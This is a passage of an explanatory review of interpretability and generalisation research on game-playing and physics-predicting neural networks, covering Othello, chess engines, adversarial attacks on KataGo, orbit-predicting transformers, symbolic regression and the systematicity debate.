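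### One rule or 960 cases

The rule for a legal move can be stated in one sentence without mentioning any particular square. Writing it out separately for every playable square, direction and number of trapped discs gives 960 cases. A network with an exact detector for each case would give the same answers on this board as a program with the general rule. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that Othello-GPT has something closer to these separate detectors, many of them only approximate.

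Gareth Evans's test, which looks for one inner state behind many abilities, gives different results for the board and for the rule. Changing the network's representation of a single square alters its predictions for every move that depends on that square, so the board representation is a common cause of many predictions. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, the network has an understanding of the state of the world. But switching off the units for one diagonal has little effect on predictions of moves that are legal through another line. If a single mechanism applied the rule everywhere, damaging it should have affected all of these predictions.

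Any computer breaks a general rule into small steps. A processor running a short program for legal moves also performs hundreds of separate checks on particular squares, but they all come from the same few lines of code, so changing one line changes every check. In Othello-GPT, each detector has its own weights, which training had to adjust separately. The network could still contain a more general mechanism among the units nobody has explained, but the parts researchers can read track a changing board without using the one rule a person would write down.

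## Chess and Go: look-ahead, learned preferences and systematic errors

Othello-GPT only had to predict legal moves, which are easier to define by a rule than good ones. A chess move is usually good because of what can follow it, so strong players look ahead, and for decades programmers wrote look-ahead search by hand. Some recent networks play very well without a separate search program. Have they learned to look ahead, or do they only recognize promising positions?

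### Tree search

In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It combined search with a largely hand-written evaluation function, a formula that scored a position by adding up points for features such as extra pieces or an exposed king.

Search works through a tree of possible continuations. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's replies leave White with a score of +3 or −5. After the second, they leave +1 or 0. The program assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the first move is worth −5, the second is worth 0, and White plays the second. Repeating this step at every level of the tree is called minimax. With about 30 legal moves per position, looking six moves ahead (three by each player) means up to 30⁶ (729 million) positions. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions per second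 and skipped branches that couldn't change the result, but at some depth it had to stop and rely on the formula.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, replaced the written formula with neural networks. Its successor AlphaZero started from only the rules of a game and learned by playing against itself. For any position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each move, called the policy, and an estimate of who will win, called the value. The search then repeatedly explores whichever move has the highest total of

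average value + policy probability × √N / (1 + n),

where N is the number of visits the search has made so far and n is the number it has made to this move. (This is a simplified version of the formula.) Suppose there are two moves, and the first has a policy probability of 95% and an average value of 0.1, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If an untried move counts as 0, the search first tries the second move after 30 visits. If the network gives the second move only 1%, that takes 260 visits. The network's preferences therefore decide how long a surprising move has to wait.

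After the search, the program plays the move with the most visits. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with the same design, learns from its games. Training adjusts the policy towards each move's share of the visits and the value towards the game's final result. The network therefore learns to give immediately an answer that previously required a search.

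Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much search adds by having several versions of these programs play each other. They used Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means scoring about ten points out of eleven:

| Program | Policy alone | Value estimates alone | Network plus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
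| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search is worth more than 500 points to each program's policy, but Leela's network is strong without it.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network by training probes on different layers and at different stages of the network's training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) gives the example of the "bishop pair", the advantage of still having both bishops. The probes detected it most clearly in the middle to late layers, and only very late in training. AlphaZero learned without human games, so it can't have picked up the concept by imitating people. But probes alone don't show that the network uses the concept.

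Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might lack. They chose positions that illustrated each concept and showed four grandmasters the moves AlphaZero preferred. The grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. The concepts are probably more general than a list of stored positions if people can learn them from a few examples and apply them elsewhere, though four players are a small sample.

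### Playing without search

Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million weights to imitate the chess engine Stockfish. They took the positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion examples. During play, the network scores each legal move and the program picks the one with the highest score.

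On the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, though only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero solved with search (95.6%). Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorized positions can't explain the result.

Some of the network's mistakes came from its training labels. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so the labels did not favour the faster win. The network could switch between winning plans from move to move without finishing any of them, and it sometimes drew or lost as a result. The researchers had to add a Stockfish check for such positions.

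In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied how Leela's network finds its moves, which a high puzzle score doesn't show. The network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares affect a decision. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn must take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on the numbers it keeps for h4.

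In their first experiment, they made a second version of each position with a small change, such as an added or missing piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they copied Leela's numbers for one square from the changed position into the original. In one middle layer, copying the numbers for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to lowering the right first move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding that one, the first move's destination and the altered square, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

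They also found attention components that carry the relevant information. One often links the third move's destination to the first move's. Cutting this link typically did more damage than cutting all 4,095 of the component's other links between pairs of squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, the damage was at least equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%. Other components follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, blocking the information that the rook components carried away from its destination usually had a large effect, while blocking the components for other pieces had little.

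Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

These results are strong evidence that the network uses future moves, but weaker evidence that it searches. A stored pattern such as "sacrifice on g6 if a rook can reach h4" would also make h4 important. Jenner and colleagues chose unusually difficult positions, didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, and don't claim to know the exact algorithm. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, with similar mechanisms at different distances. A memorized pattern is a less plausible explanation for seven moves than for three. Cruz also found evidence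 that the network considers several lines, though its behaviour varies a lot from one position to another.

*Chessformer* (2026) examined Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of different strengths. The paper found internal features for tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece can't safely move because it shields a more valuable one. These features were most active on the squares involved.

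Maia-3 takes a skill rating as an input, so Litman could change how well it plays without changing any weights. He removed each attention component in turn and measured the effect on a chosen move. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the components that mattered increased at every step. For knight forks of king and queen, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper in an eight-layer network. Blunders also came to depend on deeper layers, even though the network became less likely to choose them. A description of how a network computes something may therefore be right for one setting and wrong for another setting of the same network.

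### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's network can work out a winning move and then not play it. They applied the network's final step, which turns internal numbers into move probabilities, to the output of every layer. This shows what the network would play if it stopped at that layer. The resulting players' ratings rise from 351 at the input to 1082 at layer 10 and 2268 at the end.

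In 8,648 difficult puzzles, some earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output didn't. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. About 46% of them end in checkmate, and 87% involve a sacrifice. In 68% of cases, the network chose a quiet move, one that makes no capture and gives no check. Yet in 97% of the puzzles, its value estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the policy preferred.

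When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles, they got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's destination still mattered, and a probe could predict the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. This is evidence against the possibility that look-ahead failed in these positions and an earlier layer found the winning move by luck. Early layers favour aggressive moves, so they would sometimes pick a winning sacrifice by chance. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the last set of ordinary units, so the network often switched moves at the very end.

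The researchers used Stockfish's hand-written measures of king safety and threats to investigate what changed the answer, and found that later layers increasingly favour safe moves. They then pushed the network's internal state in the opposite direction, so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, while random pushes of the same kind recovered far fewer.

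The recovery rate should be interpreted with some caution, because most of these puzzles reward attacking play and a more aggressive network should do better on them anyway. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. If the push only removed an obstacle to a known answer, it should have solved few puzzles in the second group. The difference between the two rates still supports the researchers' explanation. Overall, the push raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

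When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move an average of 93% of the visits. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the right answer, so the training objective doesn't explain the error. Caution presumably helps in most games, and the network extends it to rare positions where it is wrong. With enough search, the full engine usually finds the winning move, but it needs more visits than it would with the policy from the second-to-last layer.

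In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced a similar error in a newer Leela network. In one position, White can give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for a different queen capture.

The network had much of the information it needed. Some features recorded that White's bishop covers h7, which stops the king from taking the queen. Another recorded the squares Black's rook defends, correctly excluding h7. When the researchers copied that feature's activity onto h7, as if the rook defended it, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. The error came from a white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the move's probability to 91.7%, and switching off only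 the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. This analysis covers only one position, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Chess960

Chess960 shuffles the pieces on each player's back row but otherwise keeps almost the same rules. Memorized openings are of little use, but general principles should still apply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 270-million-weight network of Ruoss and colleagues drops from grandmaster level to closer to amateur level when it plays Chess960. The drop doesn't show whether the network had trouble with the rules or with choosing good moves.

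Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, separated the two. They trained a new 270-million-weight network to name Stockfish's best move, without restricting it to legal moves. They also removed all training positions that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as positions with three white queens. Then they tested the network on several kinds of unfamiliar position:

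| Positions | Legal moves | Same as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The last column exaggerates the problem for starting positions, where several moves are often about equally good. The legal-move column is more informative. The network still moved legally nine times out of ten on a board with 15 knights, where a network that had only memorized which moves go with which positions would fail. On puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a piece that was shielding its own king, out of 342 positions with such a piece.

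Its choice of moves adapted less well. In ordinary chess, it finished ahead of three of the five weakened versions of Stockfish it played, but in Chess960 it finished ahead of only the weakest. Yet its Lichess rating was about the same in both games, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish calculates the same way wherever the pieces start, whereas human opponents also lose the help of familiar openings. If so, the network depends on familiar patterns, but perhaps not much more than its human opponents do.

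Lomasov and colleagues probed the network of Ruoss and colleagues and drew a harsher conclusion, attributing drops in probe accuracy on Chess960 positions to memorized patterns. A probe for outposts (well-placed knights) was 83.6% accurate on ordinary positions but 72.4% on Chess960 positions. But they had trained the probe only on ordinary positions, so the probe, rather than the network, may have failed to generalize. Probes trained only on Chess960 also did poorly, but there were just 40 example positions for each concept. The playing results are better evidence of what the network can transfer.

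### Circular groups in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones of the same colour connected along the grid lines form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, plays far better than any human professional under normal conditions.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Their first version tricked KataGo into ending the game early, and a simple added rule stopped it. The next version found a deeper weakness. It lets KataGo build a large group in the shape of a ring, surrounds the ring, and captures it. Against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, it won:

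| KataGo's search visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker loses to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before losing the ring.

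One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, and a person can understand it.

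From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training of its own, it won 47% of games against an updated network at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again and tried two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. With 65,536 visits per move, all three still lost many games to newly trained attackers that used rings:

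| Defence | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo from May 2024, trained on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences helped against attacks that KataGo had trained on, and they increased the computation needed to find new ones. But training on one kind of ring didn't protect KataGo from rings of a different size or with different stones inside, although people find these variations about equally easy to handle.

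KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups. As an invented example, suppose eight stones in a line each touch one empty point that no other stone touches, and a network counts these points by passing a running total from stone to stone in both directions, starting from the ends. Combining the totals from both directions gives the correct count of eight at every stone. A ring of eight such stones has no ends, so the total keeps going round and reaches 16 after two laps, which makes the group look safer than it is. Nobody has shown that KataGo does this, and the vision transformer's losses mean that a convolutional design can't be the whole explanation.

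### A missing rule or an overridden one

The network may make these errors because it lacks the rule it needs, or because it has the rule but something else outweighs it. For Leela's forgotten puzzles, the evidence favours the second explanation. The winning move appears inside the network, it depends partly on look-ahead, and reducing the preference for safety often brings it back. Counting only the wrong answers would therefore underestimate what the network can compute.

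Even so, Leela's network lacks a simple rule that any minimax program has, to play a forced checkmate whatever else is on the board. Minimax compares the results of different lines, so a certain win beats every other consideration. Leela's network instead weighs a checkmate against other considerations. In the position that Lin and colleagues studied, the checkmate scored 2.04 and the pawn capture 2.26, and an irrelevant pawn was enough to change the order.

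KataGo's losses look more like the result of a missing rule. More search helps, but much less than it does for forgotten puzzles, since the network misjudges the positions the search reaches. Training on examples corrects its play on particular rings but not on rings in general. A conventional program can count the empty points around any group exactly by marking each point to avoid counting it twice. KataGo's game code has to apply the capture rule when a capture happens, but the network must judge many moves earlier whether one is coming.

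The network does respond to rings, however. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in only one of them. The network's activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the activity in the same places. The network may make its mistake there, or it may lose a correct judgement from an earlier layer. Reading KataGo's value estimate layer by layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela's moves, could help tell which. If a middle layer rated the ring as lost and a later one rated it as safe, KataGo's error would be an override too.

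## Planetary orbits: predicting positions and finding the law of gravity

Planetary motion is a cleaner test than chess or Go of whether a network has found the underlying rule, because one short law produces all the data. Nobody can write a short formula for a good move in chess or Go, so it is hard to say what rule a network should have found there. Astronomers could accurately predict the positions of the planets before anyone knew the law of gravity, so good predictions alone don't show that a network has found it.

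### Kepler and Newton

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out from tables of observations that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later gave a law for the force between any two bodies:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula implies Kepler's ellipses. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that it also applies to cannonballs, tides and satellite launches.

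*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts Kepler's ellipse with a smooth line through a planet's recorded positions in the sky. The line fits the recorded dates, while the ellipse needs only a few numbers and also describes the rest of the orbit. Newton's law is more general still, because a single relation covers every planet.

The two approaches suggest different ways to predict a planet's next position. A program could work like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to all the known positions and continuing along it. Or it could work like Newton, who needs only the last two positions if the sun's mass is known. The change between them gives the planet's velocity, and the current position gives the sun's pull. For a short time step,

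next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where G times the sun's mass is also 1. Its previous position was (0.980, −0.199), it is now at (1, 0), and the time step is 0.2. The acceleration is (−1, 0), so the next position is (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

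In the study that gave Othello positions arbitrary labels, Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Each sequence listed the positions of a star and up to ten planets, at intervals of either a week or six months. The network never received masses or forces. When it predicted positions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating each planet's last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

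The researchers then fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it further on the new task of predicting the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of systems with one planet. They then applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's answers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was

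F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't even contain the distance. For comparison, they ran the same search on the answers of an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It found Newton's law in all five samples.

The network probably doesn't use the strange formulas as laws, since a search that can combine sines and cosines will return some formula for almost any set of numbers. The oracle is more informative. It contained no formula and only looked up the two most similar examples, so something close to a lookup table could pass the test if it compared cases by mass, position and velocity. The transformer failed because it didn't compare them that way.

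### The inductive bias probe

The test with Othello labels was one use of the inductive bias probe, which examines what a trained network tends to learn from a few examples. The simplest case is a walker on a line of five squares. The walker starts on square 1 and at each step moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays put. After a network has learned to predict legal moves, the probe works as follows:

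1. Decide what counts as the state. Here it is the walker's square, so the sequences R and R-R-L lead to the same state, square 2.
2. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the state, such as a random label of 0 or 1 for each square.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of this task, and record its answers for new sequences.
4. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks, starting from the original network each time.
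5. Compare the answers for pairs of sequences. R and R-R-L should always get the same answer, while sequences that end on different squares should often get different ones.

This gives two scores, one for treating identical states alike and one for telling different states apart. A perfect score is 1, and an uninformative network scores 0. On the five-square line, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top predictions were always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Its design suits a task where each move changes the state by one step.

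For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the invented answers are weighted sums of these numbers. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

In Othello, the transformer trained on games did no better on the probe than an untrained one. It scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when the researchers fine-tuned both networks to report which colour had more discs on the board, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The trained network had evidently learned something about the board that helped with the new task. The probe's poor scores therefore show what a network relies on when it has few examples, and it may be able to compute more than that.

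Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without explaining what the ten numbers were. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. Their training text covered Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied. These models date from 2025, and their results are a weak guide to what newer ones can do.

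### Damage from fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and argued that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to measure. The stars had many different masses in the original training data but all had the same mass in the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on this narrower data, the network's deeper layers carried less information about a planet's speed and its distance from the star.

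The researchers then kept the network's weights fixed and trained a linear probe to read the force from one of the deeper layers. On 50 sets of orbits unlike the training data, the probe's estimates correlated with the true forces at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had done much of the computation.

This is good evidence that the network represents something close to the force, but weaker evidence that it has learned Newton's law. The probe's estimates were off by about 25% on average. Symbolic regression on those estimates gave 1/r² plus an extra term involving distance and mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². Both studies can be right, since a network may represent the force without using it in a new task, as with Othello-GPT's board.

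### Seven thousand unrelated bins

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of 768 numbers, which started out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but before training the network has no information that they are close together.

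Training had recovered the order of the bins only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to predict each bin's position from its list of numbers and got an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. In the network's representation of space, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

They studied the problem further with a simpler task, predicting points on a wave. With V bins and D training tokens, the map's quality roughly followed

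1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with a poor map can't work out distances reliably, and so can't work out gravity. That seems too strong, because Internò and colleagues could read the force fairly well from a deeper layer of this kind of network, so later layers may correct much of the map's error.

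One remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the trouble to accumulating errors. The network uses each predicted position as an input for the next prediction, so a small error can grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

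### A window of 100 positions or two

With this problem solved, Liu and colleagues asked what the network had learned. They used a simpler set of orbits, each with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, and varied how many past positions the network could use. Linear probes then looked for the shape and orientation of the ellipse, and for the force. The R² values were:

| Positions available | Ellipse | Force |
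|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Changing only the window length was enough to move the same kind of network from something like Kepler's description to something like Newton's, and windows of intermediate length gave intermediate results. The shift was only partial, because each network also contained a good deal of information about the other description.

The force result is partly a consequence of accurate prediction. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

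acceleration = (next − 2 × current + previous) / (time step)².

If a network receives only two positions and predicts the third accurately, a weighted sum of its inputs and output gives the force in each direction. A huge lookup table that gives the third position for each pair would also pass this part of the test. The probe also recovered the overall size of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions, so that result is better evidence of something the network computes internally.

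The long window gave more accurate predictions because fitting many points averages out noise. With only two positions, an error in either one directly changes the estimated velocity. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that a world model doesn't have to include Newton's laws, since people can predict the flight of a ball without knowing them. By that standard, the network that fits ellipses is a success.

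### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that expresses the law. Kepler did this by hand, and made about 40 failed attempts to fit the orbit of Mars before he tried an ellipse. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so a program can't try them all.

Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, used neural networks to break the problem into smaller ones. In one test, their program received a table listing the gravitational force between two bodies along with nine other quantities: G, the two masses and the three coordinates of each body. It recovered Newton's law in four steps:

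1. **Units.** Both sides of a physical formula must have the same units. Dividing the force by Gm₁²/x₁² removed the units and left six ratios in place of the nine quantities, including a = m₂/m₁ and b = x₂/x₁.
2. **Symmetry.** The program trained a neural network on the table so that it could estimate the force for combinations that weren't listed. The estimates stayed the same when both bodies moved equally far in the y direction, so only the difference between their y coordinates mattered. The same was true of z. This left a, b and the two differences, g and h.
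3. **Separation.** The network's estimates showed that the function was a product of two parts, one depending only on a and the other on b, g and h.
4. **Polynomials.** The first part was simply a. One divided by the second part was a polynomial, b² − 2b + 1 + g² + h².

The result is a / ((b − 1)² + g² + h²). This is Newton's law, because the denominator is the squared distance divided by x₁². The search took about 100 minutes and a million rows of data, and it worked only if the errors in the data were tiny. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) made the method far more robust to noise. The original program found all 100 equations its creators took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software found 71.

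This method treats the network as a fitted curve, useful for finding symmetries, and the formula as the law. But the table made the program's task much easier by listing the right quantities with their units, including the force, which astronomers can't observe directly.

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) instead used 30 years of data on the real motions of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. A neural network computed the force between each pair of bodies and learned a mass for each body. Symbolic regression then tested more than 100 million formulas for the force, and the best was Newton's law of gravity.

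The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted from the true orbits after several months. When the researchers put the formula into the network and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. So the network had learned an approximation of the law, and the search recovered the exact law because it favored simple formulas.

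Language models can also propose formulas and test them. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) places them in invented worlds where recalling Newton's law isn't enough. In one two-dimensional world, gravity weakens with distance as 1/r instead of 1/r², and an extra force pushes bodies north. After 16 rounds of experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had found the 1/r law but missed the northward force, and its explanation scored 4 out of 10.

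### How much physics people put in

Lemos and colleagues say that their method needed some physics built in. They gave it Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass, and his third, that two bodies pull on each other equally in opposite directions. They also assumed that the laws are the same in every place and direction. The network had to find only the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance. According to *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), symbolic regression still relies on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinates.

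Researchers can also give a general-purpose network a physical hint during training. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins but also trained a transformer to output each planet's angular momentum. This quantity stays constant along an orbit, which is why the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Over five training runs, the average squared error of the forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.14. Part of the gain came from the extra information about masses and velocities. When both versions received these as inputs, the error was 0.23 without the hint and 0.14 with it, and the hint helped in only three of the five runs.

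However, the version that forecast ordinary orbits most accurately was not the one that learned the direction of the force best after fine-tuning.

A window of two positions is a milder assumption than any of these. It doesn't specify force, mass or the inverse square, and it would suit a pendulum or a weight on a spring equally well. But Liu and colleagues chose two because they knew that in Newtonian mechanics, position and velocity determine what happens next. They would have chosen a longer window if they had gone by forecasting accuracy. They also knew to probe for force. The network was left to find how the sun's pull depends on position, but they supplied part of the framework that makes such a law possible.

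The two-position window also works only if the sun's mass is the same in every orbit. In the earlier example, a sun twice as heavy would double the acceleration and put the planet's next position at x = 0.940 instead of 0.980. A network that receives only two positions can't tell these cases apart, so it must give the same answer for both. Newton's formula applies to the heavier sun once the value for the mass is changed, but the network has at best learned the pull of one particular sun. The stars' masses vary in the data of Vafa and colleagues, so a network would need at least a third position to work out the mass.

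## Whether networks can bind parts into structures, as symbol systems do

Newton's formula works for any star because its symbol for mass is a slot that any value can fill. The sentence "Cats chase dogs" also has slots, one for the chaser and one for the target, and swapping the nouns changes the meaning. A symbol system can easily record what is in each slot. A network has only lists of numbers, called vectors, and it isn't obvious how a vector can record which animal is doing the chasing. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

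### The argument from systematic thought

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, a philosopher and a cognitive scientist, argued that this problem ruled out connectionism as a theory of the mind. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.
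3. Symbol systems have such parts. The symbol for Mary is literally a piece of the expression "John loves Mary", and the same piece can go in the other position.
4. The representations in a connectionist network have no such parts, unless someone uses the network to build a symbol system.
5. Connectionism therefore either fails to explain systematic thought or describes only the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

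*Systematicity redux* presents the conclusion as a dilemma for connectionists, whose theory is either inadequate or no alternative to symbols.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast speaking a language with memorizing a phrase book. Someone who has memorized a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas no native speaker has this gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animals to be systematic too, because they would find it strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

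For the fourth premise, they considered a network with separate units for "John as subject", "Mary as object" and so on. These units can distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" switches on the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific units, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", would fix this, but the network would then need about as many units as there are sentences. "John as subject" and "John as object" also have nothing in common except the labels people give them, so a network could have one without the other.

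The third premise is weaker than it seems, because a symbol system guarantees systematic thought only if its grammar puts John and Mary in the same category. A programmer could write a grammar in which only John can be a subject and only Mary an object. That program would manipulate symbols but be unable to express "Mary loves John". Since symbols make systematic thought easy but not inevitable, it matters what each kind of system tends to learn.

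### Copying even numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) tested this with a very simple rule. He trained networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers but gave them only even numbers, which end in 0. The networks learned to copy those, but when he tried odd numbers, they typically copied 1111111111 as 1111111110. Adults who saw a five-digit version of the same examples expected 11111 to give 11111.

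Marcus varied the number of units and layers, the size of the training steps and the order of the examples, but none of these changes helped. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers copied them perfectly. So some weights can copy every number, but training on only even numbers doesn't produce them.

The reason lies in how backpropagation changes a weight:

change in weight = step size × error signal × activity of the unit the weight comes from.

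The last input digit is always 0 during training, so the weights leading from it never change and keep their random starting values. The correct last output digit is also always 0, so its unit fits every training example by learning to stay off. What the network learns about the other nine digits doesn't help with the tenth, because each output unit's incoming weights depend only on that unit's own errors, and the network is in effect solving ten separate problems.

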